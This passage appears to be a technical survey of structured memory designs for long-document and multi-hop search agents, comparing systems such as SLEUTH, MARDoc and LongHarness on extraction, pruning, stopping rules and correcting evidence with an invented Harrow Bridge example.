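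At chunk 2, the memory held an open question about when a mill closed and a fact about a mill closing. In the Refine step, a model might have assumed without evidence that both concerned the same mill and removed the question. That guess would have been right here, but if the steel had come from another mill, the agent would have stopped looking for that mill's closing date.

Now suppose that a line of workers reads the same text and passes on summaries. The first worker writes that Ada Lorne designed the bridge, which opened in 1931, and that the text has not yet identified the mill. The second might write:

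> Ada Lorne designed the Harrow Bridge, which opened in 1931. The current section describes the decline of the region's steel industry and does not mention the bridge.

This is all accurate, but it omits the closing date. The third worker reads that the steel came from Tarn and the fourth reads when Lorne was born, but neither can recover the date. The manager has to either report the date as unknown or guess.

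With so little text, a good model would probably keep the date, especially since the question mentions a mill closing. It is more likely to lose the date if chunk 2 is a long chapter with the closing dates of thirty mills. *Preview-Guided Memory* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which MemAgent failed this way. The question was about the birth date of the author whose novel became the film *Here We Go Round the Mulberry Bush*. MemAgent noted Hunter Davies's birth date at chunk 11 but dropped it at chunk 16, while reading about the nursery rhyme of the same name. It learned that Davies had written the novel at chunk 22.

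COSMIR would keep the Tarn date because it adds facts to a list instead of rewriting everything, and because the planner's broad question about steel mills makes the date worth recording. Neither reason depends on separating evidence from inference, so a single list filled under the same rules would also have kept the date. COSMIR outscored Chain of Agents in every comparison that Gupta and colleagues ran, but the systems differ in the planner, the list and the separation, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the separation.

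### Choosing the chunk size

With small chunks, the agent updates its memory more often, and it can lose information at each update. *MINTEval* (2026) reports that MemAgent generally did better with larger chunks, and gives this as the likely reason. Large chunks are also more likely to keep related facts together. If all four passages about the Harrow Bridge were in one chunk, the agent wouldn't need notes to connect them.

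But models also overlook more as their input grows. According to *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025), splitting a text helps when these errors grow faster than the input and the chunks don't depend too much on one another. Multi-hop questions are difficult whether or not the text is split, because the text is long and its chunks depend on one another. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests memory systems on healthcare tasks, found that larger chunks usually helped, but only up to a point, because the extra text can make important facts harder to find.

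Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku with windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens on questions about books and film scripts. Scores rose as the window grew to 16,000 tokens, then levelled off.

Two sets of results from overlapping teams at Microsoft suggest that small chunks can greatly reduce a weaker model's accuracy. Both used Chain of Agents with 8,000 tokens of memory on multiple-choice questions about novels. Gupta and colleagues got 65% from Qwen3-14B and 86% from the stronger GPT-4.1 with chunks of 64,000 tokens. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026) got 25% and 83% with chunks of 8,000 tokens in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*. Guessing among four options would score about 25%. A novel of 256,000 tokens takes four memory updates with the larger chunks and 32 with the smaller, and Qwen may not have been able to retain facts through that many rewrites.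 The later experiment also capped Qwen's reasoning at 4,000 tokens per step, so chunk size may not explain the whole gap.

COSMIR doesn't rewrite the facts it has gathered, so it should be less sensitive to the number of updates. Moderate chunks are therefore a reasonable choice, but Gupta and colleagues tested only one chunk size.

### How much to extract before relevance is known

If Extract misses a fact, the later steps can't recover it unless the text repeats it. Gupta and colleagues tested how much this matters by using Qwen3-14B for extraction and GPT-4.1 for every other step. On multiple-choice questions, this mixed version and one that used Qwen throughout both scored about 66%, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 throughout. On free-form questions, the mixed version did slightly better than Qwen alone but was still much closer to it than to GPT-4.1. Weak extraction is therefore enough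 to lose most of the benefit of using GPT-4.1 for the other steps. They didn't test the opposite combination, so it is unknown whether strong extraction could make up for weak inference.

The obvious response is to extract generously, and COSMIR's prompt does ask for all facts that could help. But there is a limit to what this can achieve in a memory of fixed size. Liang and colleagues prove it for a simple case. Suppose that the first chunk contains *d* independent yes-or-no facts, that the second reveals which one the question is about, and that each fact is equally likely to be the one. A reader that keeps *b* bits of notes between the chunks and answers wrongly with probability *e* must satisfy

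*b* ≥ *d* [1 − *h*(*e*)], where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

The function *h* is 0 for a reader that is never wrong and 1 for a reader that guesses by flipping a coin. With 1,000 facts, perfect accuracy takes 1,000 bits and 90% accuracy takes about 531. A reader that knows in advance which fact matters needs one bit.

Real texts are easier to handle than this, because the question rules out most facts from the start. An agent asked about the Harrow Bridge can ignore the weather. COSMIR's planner further narrows the set of relevant facts, but it has no access to the text, so it can't identify Tarn as relevant.

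Liang and colleagues supply that information with a quick first pass, in which the model writes a short preview of each chunk's topics without seeing the question. A second component uses the previews and the question to choose which chunks to read closely, and the model sees the previews of neighbouring chunks as it takes notes. A preview of chunk 3 that listed "steel for the Harrow Bridge, Tarn" would show that the closing date in chunk 2 was worth keeping. The model is prompted to use previews only as a guide and to take new facts from the chunk itself. A structured memory should have the same rule, because a preview is the model's description of a passage and does not belong in the evidence field.

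On padded HotpotQA questions, the final notes contained 86% of the facts needed for the answer, compared with 66% for MemAgent. Accuracy rose only from 76% to 79%, and the system used 29% more tokens. HotpotQA's shortcuts may partly explain the small gain in accuracy. The gain was also small because the model can have the right facts and still answer wrongly. Of 63 errors that Liang and colleagues traced to a particular stage, 22 arose while the model was updating its notes and 33 while it was writing the final answer.

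Changing the reading order can also help. Gupta, Singh and colleagues start with the chunk most similar to the question and work outwards through a tree that links similar chunks. For the Harrow Bridge, the agent would probably read chunk 1 or chunk 3 first, and might learn about Tarn before it reached the closing date. This order improved Chain of Agents in all nine of their main comparisons, usually by two to five points. However, the agent needs the whole text in advance, and in a novel or a case history the order may separate events from what led up to them.

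Another option is to accept that the first reading will miss things and reread the text with a narrower question, as MemReread does. With full rereading, it scored 58% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The narrower question matters, because the model scored 54% when it read four copies of the text in a row with no new question. Full rereading is slow, but Ji and colleagues also built a faster version that rereads only the eighth of the chunks that best match the narrower question. This version scored 53% and took about 1.4 times as long as MemAgent.

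Extracting too much also causes problems. It filled MemAgent's notes in the Warrier case, and in COSMIR it makes the agent delete facts sooner.

### When to prune

COSMIR limits the gathered facts to a fixed fraction of the chunk length and deletes the oldest first. This is simple and needs no judgement from the model, but age is a poor measure of relevance. The oldest facts not yet connected to others are often the ones needed to answer a multi-hop question.

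The timing makes this worse, because COSMIR prunes after Extract and before Infer. Suppose the evidence field for the Harrow Bridge had room for only four facts. When the agent added Lorne's birth date at chunk 4, it would delete E1, the record that she designed the bridge. It would keep E2, the year the bridge opened, which the question doesn't require. The Infer step would then have a birth date for someone with no known connection to the bridge. If the agent pruned after Infer instead, it could still reach the answer, though its memory would be slightly larger for one call.

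Inferred facts have no such limit, so an inference can outlast its evidence. If the text went on for several more chunks, the agent would delete E3 and E4 but keep I1. It could still use I1, but nobody could check it, and the assumption about Tarn's only mill would be hidden again.

With dependency links, the harness could protect any evidence entry that supports a current inference and delete unlinked entries first. That would keep I1 checkable, but it could also make the original problem worse. After chunk 2, the Tarn closing date had no links, so it would be among the first entries deleted.

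Storing old entries is safer than deleting any of them. The harness can move them out of the context window and store them with their source links, so that the model can look them up when it needs them for an open question. If E1 had been stored, the agent could have recovered it at chunk 4 by searching for Lorne's name.

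## Filling the fields while searching, and deciding when to answer

An agent that reads a text in order can stop at the last chunk, but one that searches has no such end point. After every result, it has to decide what to look for next and whether it has enough to answer. SLEUTH and MARDoc both use their memory to make these decisions. In SLEUTH, the agent that searches also keeps the notes, while in MARDoc a separate agent writes them.

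### How SLEUTH chooses the next search

SLEUTH is a prompt for an ordinary tool-using agent and needs no extra training. Liu gives the agent three tools: a search that returns the three paragraphs sharing the most words with the query, a lookup that fetches a paragraph by its title, and a command that submits the answer. The agent has 20 turns. After every tool call, the model writes out its whole memory again in a fixed notation. Late in a search about the invented Harrow Bridge, the memory might look like this:

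| Field | Entries |
|---|---|
| Confirmed facts | F1: Ada Lorne designed the Harrow Bridge (source: Harrow Bridge). F2: Lorne was born in January 1889 (source: Ada Lorne). F3: Workers at Tarn rolled the bridge's steel (source: Tarn). F4: The Tarn mill closed in December 1952 (source: Steel towns). |
| Active hypotheses | H1: The designer was 63. Confidence: medium. Supports: F1, F2, F3, F4. Contradicts: none. |
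| Open questions | Q1: Did Tarn have more than one mill? Action: search for "Tarn steel mills". Priority: high. |

The prompt sets out four steps for each update:

1. **Extract facts.** The model adds new statements from the tool result, each with its source. Earlier facts always stay.
2. **Update hypotheses.** The model decides whether the new facts support or contradict each hypothesis, adjusts its confidence, and adds any new candidates.
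3. **Update questions.** The model removes questions it can now answer and adds those whose answers would most change the ranking of the hypotheses.
4. **Choose an action.** The model runs the search attached to the highest-priority question. If no questions remain and one hypothesis has high confidence, it answers.

In the example, step 4 sends the agent to look for a second mill, the only thing that could still overturn its answer. Without the open question, it might instead have looked up Lorne's birth date again.

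The method relies on the model to base its search on the top question. Liu describes a check that the harness can run on the memory's notation, but not one that compares the search with the top question.

### A question with four hops

One of MuSiQue's questions asks who won the Indy car race in the largest city of the state that the performer of *Mingus Plays Piano* comes from. Liu publishes SLEUTH's run on it. At turn 1, the agent split the problem into four open questions, and it then answered them in order:

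| Turn | New fact | Source | Next open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The album is by Charles Mingus. | Article on the album | Which state is Mingus from? |
| 4 | Mingus was born in Nogales, Arizona. | Article on Mingus | What is the largest city in Arizona? |
| 6 | The largest city in Arizona is Phoenix. | Article on Tucson | Who won the Indy car race there? |
| 11 | Mario Andretti won the race. | Article on the Phoenix Grand Prix | None |

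The question about the race was on the list from the start, but the agent couldn't write a good query for it until it had the name of the city. At turn 8, it searched for "IndyCar race Phoenix" and found the right article.

Liu ran the same question with ReAct, a standard way of running agents in which the reasoning and every tool result stay in one growing conversation. By turn 3, the ReAct agent had found that Mingus came from Arizona. It then searched for Indy car races in Arizona without settling on Phoenix. Between turns 9 and 14, it looked up Mingus's biography and Arizona's largest city again. It then retrieved the article on the Grand Prix several times but ran out of turns without extracting the winner. Both agents had retrieved all four paragraphs they needed.

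The published trace of SLEUTH's run contains no hypotheses, so its success in this case seems to have come from the facts and questions. The case was also chosen to show SLEUTH at its best. Across all 405 four-hop questions, SLEUTH got 59 right that ReAct got wrong, and the reverse happened on 14.

### MARDoc's three agents

MARDoc answers questions about long PDFs, including their charts and tables. Before any question arrives, a parser turns the document into an outline, and a model adds short descriptions of the images. Three agents then work in rounds, using the same underlying model with different prompts.

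- **The Explorer** searches the document. It can look for keywords, open sections and paragraphs, and view pages, images and tables, with up to ten tool calls per round.
- **The Refiner** reads the record of the Explorer's calls, results and reasoning. It writes an Evidence Memory, which holds statements with their sources, and a Reasoning Memory, which holds numbered steps that each name the evidence they depend on.
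- **The Reflector** sees only the question and this memory. It gives the answer, declares the question unanswerable, or names what is missing.

Chen and colleagues write a round, in slightly simplified notation, as

*T*ₜ = Explorer(*Q*, *O*, *M*ₜ₋₁, *R*ₜ₋₁)

*M*ₜ = Refiner(*Q*, *T*ₜ, *M*ₜ₋₁)

Here *Q* is the question, *O* the outline, *T*ₜ the record of the search in round *t*, *M*ₜ the memory and *R*ₜ the Reflector's instructions. The next round receives *M*ₜ and *R*ₜ but not *T*ₜ, so the Explorer starts each round with a short memory instead of everything it has already read.

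Chen and colleagues illustrate the loop with a survey report. The question was how many Republicans and Republican-leaning independents favoured building a strong trade relationship with China, to the nearest hundred. In the first round, the Explorer found a chart that put the share at 26%, multiplied this by all 2,596 people in the survey, and answered 700. The Refiner copied the figures and the faulty calculation into the memory. The Reflector identified 2,596 as the total for all respondents and noted that the number of Republicans and leaners was missing. In the second round, the Explorer searched for that group by name and found its size, 1,106, in a table. Multiplying 1,106 by 26% gave about 288, so the answer became 300.

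In MARDoc, the Reflector's instructions take the place of an open-questions field. When Chen and colleagues let the Reflector reject an answer but not explain what was missing, accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc fell from 57.1% to 53.9%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose as they allowed up to three rounds and fell slightly at four, and they set the limit at three.

MARDoc's two memories are less strictly separated than their names suggest. The Refiner's prompt gives facts, numbers and intermediate conclusions as examples of "core evidence nodes", so the model can put a conclusion in the Evidence Memory while following its instructions.

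Two different systems are called SLEUTH, and both papers have a first author named Liu. Chen and colleagues list the earlier system in their results, from *Resolving Evidence Sparsity* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It scores 52.8% on MMLongBench-Doc, against MARDoc's 52.7% on the same small model. It retrieves five page images, and four agents then extract clues, discard irrelevant pages, judge the question's difficulty and answer.

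### Who should write the notes

With a single agent, the model that writes an entry has just read the passage and has the reason for the search in its context. SLEUTH differs from ReAct only in its prompt, so the search results stay in the conversation. If the model fails to record a fact, it may still notice it later. The drawback is repetition, and SLEUTH used 29% more tokens than ReAct on four-hop questions. Its memory stayed small, though, growing from about two facts to about four in runs of at least 14 turns.

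With a separate note-taker, the searching agent can concentrate on searching, and the note-taker's prompt can deal only with what belongs in the memory. But anything the Refiner leaves out is missing from the next round unless the Explorer finds it again. The Refiner also replaces the old memory each time, as MemAgent does with its notes, so it can drop a good entry. In the survey example, the second memory no longer included the total of 2,596 respondents, which did no harm because that total was the wrong figure to use.

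The Reflector never receives the document, so it can catch a missing number or a bad step but not a misread chart. If the Refiner had written 62% instead of 26%, nothing in the memory would have revealed the mistake. The three agents share a model, so they may miss the same errors.

*QUEST* (2026) describes a research agent with a "State Summarizer" that sorts information into trusted and uncertain. For each uncertain item, it records what is missing or in conflict, along with the exact page to visit or query to run. It sorts statements by how settled they are rather than by source, so a confident inference and a quoted fact could both count as trusted. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), researcher agents submit a value and its evidence for each sub-question, and the submission is reviewed before the value enters the shared memory. Review is most useful at this point because later searches build on whatever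 the memory contains.

Neither Liu nor Chen and colleagues compared one note-taker with several on the same questions, so the choice depends mainly on token use, running time and how reliably the model follows instructions. On a sample of 200 questions, MARDoc used about 123,000 tokens and took 65 seconds per question, compared with about 100,000 tokens and 49 seconds for DocAgent, an earlier system.

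### When the model stops keeping its notes

A single agent has to update its notes while it works on the problem, and some models don't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed SLEUTH's format without help. Z.ai's GLM-5 followed the same prompt on only about 15% of turns and wrote unstructured reasoning on the rest.

Liu first rewrote the prompt with clearer markers between the fields, which raised the share to about 90%. Liu then had the harness check each response, reject any without the proper notation, and remind the model of the format, which raised the share to about 99%. The model received an average of 1.2 reminders per question, with a limit of five, and rejected responses did not count towards the 20 turns.

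The scores below are exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer after simple normalisation. All are for GLM-5.

| Questions | ReAct | SLEUTH, original prompt | SLEUTH, new prompt and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.6% | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| MuSiQue, two hops | 55.4% | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| MuSiQue, three hops | 49.7% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| MuSiQue, four hops | 37.8% | 29.9% | 48.9% |

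On four-hop questions, the two changes together raised SLEUTH's exact match by 19 points. The gain over ReAct was smaller, at 11 points, because SLEUTH with the original prompt did worse than ReAct on every set. Adding memory fields to a prompt without checking whether the model fills them in may make an agent worse.

Liu concludes that keeping to the format, "not model capability", explains the improvement, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Liu reports no accuracy for the new prompt without the check, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The new prompt was also written for GLM-5, while the ReAct agent received no such tailoring. Liu replies that ReAct has no format to enforce. That is a reason to leave out the check, but it doesn't explain why ReAct's prompt wasn't tailored too.

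Some of the gain may have a more mechanical explanation. Under a SLEUTH rule described below, the agent is supposed to answer once it has used most of its turns and recorded at least two facts. If GLM-5 rarely wrote facts in the proper notation, the harness may have had nothing to count, so the rule may seldom have applied. This could matter a lot on four-hop questions, where GLM-5 ran out of turns 35% of the time with ReAct and less than 12% of the time with the enforced version of SLEUTH.

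The check also confirms only that the three fields are present, so an agent could pass it with an invented fact and a plausible title. Since the harness already has the paragraphs, it could easily confirm that each title exists and that the agent has retrieved the paragraph, much as LongHarness does with its registered passages.

### When the agent keeps checking

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no rule about when to stop, SLEUTH ran out of turns on 24.7% of the four-hop questions. In 92% of those cases, the correct answer appeared in the agent's history. Liu uses the term "evidence sufficiency problem" for when an agent has found enough to answer but keeps verifying.

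The instructions alone did not stop the model from continuing to search. SLEUTH's published prompt tells it to "call finish() IMMEDIATELY" when a hypothesis reaches high confidence. But the model also sets the confidence, so it can always leave a hypothesis at medium and think of another question.

Liu's remedy is a commitment trigger. The harness sends the agent a message at turn *t* if

*t* ≥ α*T* and |*F*ₜ| ≥ τ

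where *T* is the number of turns allowed, |*F*ₜ| is the number of confirmed facts, α is 0.7 and τ is 2. With 20 turns, the message arrives at turn 14 at the earliest. It instructs the agent to build an answer from its facts and hypotheses without searching further. About two thirds of four-hop runs end before then.

By design, the trigger ignores the list of open questions. In a multi-hop problem, each answer raises the next question, so the list is rarely empty until the end. When Liu required an empty list before the trigger could fire, it almost never fired, and exact match fell by about four points.

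Liu tested six trigger times on the 405 four-hop questions and compared them with having no trigger:

| Trigger | Exact match | Ran out of turns | Exact match among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 6 | 48.1% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| Turn 8 | 51.4% | 2.7% | 52.8% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Turn 12 | 52.1% | 8.4% | 56.9% |
| Turn 14 | 53.1% | 11.1% | 58.9% |
| Turn 16 | 51.4% | 14.8% | 59.7% |
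| No trigger | 49.1% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| ReAct, no trigger | 42.0% | 17.8% | 51.1% |

An early trigger gets an answer to almost every question, but more of the answers are wrong, while a late one leaves more questions unanswered. Between these extremes, the exact turn matters little. Turn 10 scores within about one question of turn 14 and would save several searches on the hardest problems. Liu chose turn 14 using the same questions that produced SLEUTH's headline result, so that result is probably slightly too high.

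With the trigger at turn 14, 11.1% of runs still ended without an answer. The trigger is a message, and the agent can keep searching after it arrives.

The 92% figure only measures whether the answer was in the history, not whether the agent had recognised it. Each question comes with only 20 paragraphs, and the agents retrieved more than 90% of the supporting ones, so the answer would usually be in the history anyway. ReAct was shown the article on the Grand Prix several times but never identified Andretti as the winner.

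The sweep gives a rough idea of how often the agent did have the answer. The agent ran out of turns on about 100 questions without the trigger and about 45 with it. The trigger therefore produced about 55 more answers, but exact match rose by only 4 points, or about 16 questions. On this estimate, fewer than a third of the extra answers were right. The real share could be somewhat higher, since the trigger also interrupts some runs that would have reached the right answer without it. Even so, the agent seems to have been stuck rather than overcautious in many of the runs where it ran out of turns.

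### Does the trigger need a structured memory?

Liu sent the same message at turn 14 to the ReAct agent, which keeps no separate notes. Its exact match rose from 42.0% to 42.2%, a difference of one question, while SLEUTH's rose from 49.1% to 53.1%. Liu concludes that the trigger works only if the agent has organised memory to answer from.

That is a plausible reading, but the control doesn't rule out others. The message refers to confirmed facts and hypotheses, which a ReAct agent doesn't have. Liu also doesn't report how often ReAct ran out of turns after receiving the message, so the agent may have answered wrongly or kept searching. And the comparison can't show that keeping facts apart from hypotheses made the trigger work, because it is between an agent with a structured memory and one with no notes.

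The trigger also explains less than half of SLEUTH's four-hop gain over ReAct, though Liu attributes most of the gain to it. SLEUTH was 7 points ahead without the trigger, and adding it increased the lead by 4.

Other experiments show that forcing an answer can help agents without structured notes. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that the researchers could make fail, so that it returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. They asked each model whether the latest result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that this question did not appear in the agent's own run. The models correctly called 97 to 100% of the failed results useless, but most models kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached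 that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues then tried to get the agents to stop searching by themselves. They stated the stopping rule in the prompt, attached a penalty to each search, and showed three of the smaller models a running count of useless results. None of these reliably made the agents stop in response to the evidence. A rule in the harness did work. After five useless results in a row, it removed every action except answering. Averaged over six patterns of failure, this raised success by about 3 to 10 points for five of the models.

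These agents were giving up on a broken tool, whereas SLEUTH's trigger is for an agent that has probably found what it needs. Many of the recovered answers must also have come from the model's training, because the search had returned nothing relevant. In a document agent, such an answer would have no evidence entry behind it and should carry a warning. In both cases, a model can judge its situation correctly and still not act on that judgement. The same problem occurs in programming. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on obstacles that only a person could remove. The agents gathered enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, yet used up their whole budget in 33.5%.

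### Stopping on evidence instead of time

A trigger based on turns is weak because it depends on the budget, which is unrelated to how hard the question is. Doubling SLEUTH's turns to 40 would move the message from turn 14 to turn 28. In experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, small models behaved similarly when the prompt stated their budget. They answered at the eighth action when given 8 and at the sixteenth when given 16, but succeeded no more often with the larger budget.

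It would be more natural to stop when the evidence is complete. Liu tried four rules of this general kind, all with SLEUTH's memory:

- Commit when every sub-question is resolved: 47.2%.
- Move through the sub-questions in order and never reopen one: 45.7%.
- Search only for evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses: 47.2%.
- Search freely, then check the whole chain before answering: 42.5%.

All four did worse than having no stopping rule, which scored 49.1%. Liu says the first may do worse because the agent splits the question badly at the start, or marks a sub-question as resolved on weak evidence to move on.

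The agent in those tests judged its own progress. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) uses a separate model trained for that job. It starts from a list of claims that the evidence must support, one for each hop. After each search, the trained model compares the new sentences with each claim, and the agent stops when every claim has a match. With claims taken from the datasets' annotations, an agent based on a 3-billion-parameter model needed 20 to 45% fewer rounds of searching, and its accuracy hardly changed. The savings were smaller when a model had to write the claims from the question alone, as it would in practice. The steps of a search are hard to list in advance, a difficulty Liu also describes.

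HALT also found the opposite failure, in which an agent stops searching too early. The smaller agent used up its search budget on 78 to 88% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter agent nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51 to 79% of questions it did so before every claim had a match. When Roh and Han made it continue on 511 such questions from HotpotQA, its exact-match score rose from 16% to 32%. A commitment trigger does not help an agent like this, and an instruction to answer immediately could make the problem worse.

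The size of the collection also matters. SLEUTH searched only 20 paragraphs per question, while *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) followed six agents searching about 100,000 documents. After an agent had found its first document containing the answer, 58 to 74% of its later searches produced no new evidence, which is consistent with needless checking. But in 48 to 64% of the failed runs, the agent never found such a document. Those agents kept searching because they didn't have the answer. They needed better queries, since telling them to commit would have produced a guess.

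A structured memory can help distinguish these cases. If the hypothesis has a supporting fact for each hop, further searching is probably a waste. If the same question is still open after several searches that found no new facts, the agent should rephrase the query or try another route. SLEUTH's trigger counts facts but doesn't check what they support, so two facts about the same hop satisfy it.

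The harness can also check an answer after the agent decides to give it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Jason Liu, 2026) describes a system in which an agent may report a task as complete only if every claim in its answer cites valid evidence from the run and a program can reconstruct the claimed value from that evidence. This check establishes that the record supports the answer, but the answer could still be false. In tests on synthetic tasks with deliberate faults, the system allowed none of 288 unsafe completions, while a critic used for comparison allowed 252.

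Such a check would work well alongside a time limit. The limit would keep an agent from searching forever, and the check would determine whether the agent gives the user a supported answer or a best guess with the missing steps listed. If the memory has dependency links and an open-questions field, it already contains most of the information for that list.

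## Correcting evidence and the conclusions that depend on it

An answer can cite a valid entry for every step and still be wrong, because a source may contain an error or the agent may have misread it. When the agent discovers the mistake, it has to correct the evidence entry and then every conclusion that depends on it. The conclusions are easier to miss, especially when several steps separate them from the mistake.

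### A correction to the Harrow Bridge example

After four chunks about the invented Harrow Bridge, the agent had concluded that the designer, Ada Lorne, was 63 when the Tarn mill closed in December 1952. Suppose a fifth chunk contains a correction: the mill closed in December 1954, and the earlier date was a printer's error. Three entries need replacing:

| Identifier | Statement | Links | Status |
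|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | The Tarn mill closed in December 1952. | Chunk 2 | Superseded by E6 |
| E6 | The Tarn mill closed in December 1954. | Chunk 5 | Active |
| I1 | The mill that rolled the bridge's steel closed in December 1952. | E3, E4 | Superseded by I3 |
| I3 | The mill that rolled the bridge's steel closed in December 1954. | E4, E6 | Active |
| I2 | The bridge's designer was 63 when the mill closed. | E1, E5, I1 | Superseded by I4 |
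| I4 | The bridge's designer was 65 when the mill closed. | E1, E5, I3 | Active |

The entries for the designer (E1), her birth date (E5) and the origin of the steel (E4) stay as they were. I2 has no direct link to E3, so an agent that looked only for entries citing E3 would correct I1 and leave the answer at 63.

E3 is still an accurate record of what chunk 2 contains, so it is better to mark it as superseded than to delete it. Anyone who later finds the 1952 date can then see that the agent had read it and why the agent used a different date.

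Other changes need different treatment. If chunk 5 gave the 1954 date without mentioning the earlier one, the two passages would disagree. Both entries should stay active, and choosing between them would be an inference. If chunk 5 reported only that the 1952 date came from a forged letter, the agent should retract E3 without a replacement. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) defines withdrawing a statement as removing it from the premises without asserting its opposite. The mill may still have closed in 1952, so the closing date becomes an open question again.

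### How LongHarness revises evidence

LongHarness has separate operations for adding, correcting and retracting evidence. At each turn, the model receives the question, a map of the documents, the evidence bank, the conclusion state, its remaining budget and the full history of the run. It then chooses one operation:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Returns the locations of matching passages, with short snippets |
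| Read | Returns up to 16,384 tokens of source text and registers the passages |
| Upsert | Adds evidence entries, each of which must cite a registered passage |
| Revise | Replaces an active entry with a corrected one, or retracts it |
| Compute | Evaluates an arithmetic expression and checks the entries cited for it |
| Final | Submits the answer with the entries that support it |

The model must open a passage before recording evidence from it, because a search snippet cannot support an evidence entry. The harness checks each proposed entry separately and may accept only some of a batch. Once an entry is accepted, its identifier and wording never change. Superseded entries stay in the record, but calculations and final answers cannot cite them.

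The conclusion state has three lists: established conclusions, hypotheses with some support, and gaps. Entries in the first two lists must cite active evidence. Ideas with no support yet go in the list of gaps. To change a list, the model writes a new version of it, and any list it leaves out stays the same.

Huang and colleagues describe the work as a cycle between evidence *E* and conclusions *C*, given a question *q* and documents *D*:

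*E*′ = A(*q*, *D*, *E*, *C*)

*C*′ = R(*q*, *E*′, *C*)

In step A, the model uses its current conclusions and gaps to guide the search for more evidence. It is prompted to start with the gap most likely to change the answer and to "search for the missing distinction, not only for the question topic". Once it has two closing dates, for example, the agent should look for a third source on the Tarn mill instead of searching for the Harrow Bridge again. In step R, the model revises its conclusions using the updated evidence.

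For the correction in chunk 5, a run could go like this:

1. The model reads the passage, and the harness registers it.
2. The model revises E3 and cites the new passage. The harness creates E6 and marks E3 as superseded.
3. Having seen that the harness accepted the change, the model computes Lorne's age from the new date.
4. The model rewrites its established conclusions and submits 65, citing E1, E4, E5 and E6.

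The model can't change its evidence and its conclusions in the same turn. This prevents it from basing a conclusion on an entry that the harness then rejects.

Huang and colleagues show why this matters with a question about the geometric mean of 80 monthly Treasury expenditures. They gave it to LongHarness and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both running on the same model. Codex found the right table within 22 commands but later made 103 reads in a row, working backwards through the documents. It calculated 4,958.09 million dollars using a figure of 4,100 for May 1942, then recognised that the corrected figure was 4,400 but didn't change its answer. LongHarness recorded the 4,400 and listed as a gap whether the other issues were consistent. While checking them, it corrected two more entries. It reached the right answer, 4,962.46, in ten actions.

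The two answers differ by less than a tenth of a percent, so a marking scheme that allowed small errors would have counted Codex's answer as correct. The case is a random pick from the questions Codex got wrong, so it can illustrate the failure but can't show which harness handles corrections better overall. In a broader test, accuracy fell when Huang and colleagues let the agent add evidence but not revise it.

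### What LongHarness leaves to the model

When an evidence entry becomes inactive, LongHarness does not rewrite the conclusions that cite it. The harness logs which conclusions have lost a reference, but the model can keep those conclusions and continue searching. Before accepting an answer, the harness checks only the identifiers submitted with it. It would accept 63 with E1, E4, E5 and E6 attached, because all four are active and it doesn't test whether 63 follows from them. The compute operation also doesn't check that the numbers in an expression match the entries cited for them.

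It may make sense to leave the rewriting to the model, because a conclusion may have other support or need only a small qualification, and a program can't easily judge that from a sentence. But the harness could at least block a final answer while any established conclusion still cites an inactive entry. It already logs those conclusions, so the check would add almost no overhead.

LongHarness makes stale conclusions easier to find. Its prompt requires a derived conclusion to cite all the evidence it depends on, including the evidence behind earlier steps. The statement that Lorne was 63 would therefore cite E3 directly, and the log would flag it without following a chain through I1. This works only if the model lists all the evidence. If it cites only the last step, the link to E3 is lost.

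### Keeping every fact

Because SLEUTH keeps every earlier fact, its agent cannot retract one. Liu chose to keep them all so that early findings would not get lost as the conversation grows.

A SLEUTH agent can still update its hypotheses when it learns new facts. After reading the correction, it would add the 1954 date as a new fact, list it as contradicting the hypothesis that Lorne was 63, and add a hypothesis that she was 65. But the old date would stay among the confirmed facts and count as evidence against the right answer, because nothing in the format records that the new date replaces it.

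The rule does more harm when the agent has misread a passage. Suppose the source gave 1954 from the start and the agent wrote 1952. Even if the agent reread the passage and found its mistake, it would have to keep the false statement listed as a confirmed fact. An early error can persist this way because each later step treats it as settled. Liu tested SLEUTH on short sets of Wikipedia paragraphs that rarely correct one another, so the results give little indication of how often this would happen with real reports.

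The prompt for a forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) also makes the evidence list append-only, but it gives each entry a status. The agent changes the status to "superseded" when later evidence overrides the entry. Old entries stay in the list, and the agent can still tell which facts are current. SLEUTH could adopt this by adding one field.

### Truth maintenance

Researchers worked on withdrawing conclusions automatically long before language models. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the method to a master's thesis that Jon Doyle wrote at MIT in 1978 and published the following year. Doyle described a separate module, the truth maintenance system, that kept track of beliefs for a problem-solving program.

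Each derived belief has one or more justifications, each a set of other beliefs that together support it. A belief stands if it is an accepted premise, or if every belief in at least one of its justifications stands. Support must also lead back to accepted premises, so two beliefs supported only by each other do not stand.

When the program withdraws a premise, the system checks the beliefs that depend on it and withdraws any left without a justification. If E3 is withdrawn, I1 loses its only justification, so the system withdraws I1 too. The only justification for I2 includes I1, so the system also withdraws I2, the answer of 63. The beliefs about Lorne's birth and the origin of the steel are unaffected. The system does not work out the new answer, 65. The problem solver has to do that, and until it does, the program has no answer rather than a wrong one.

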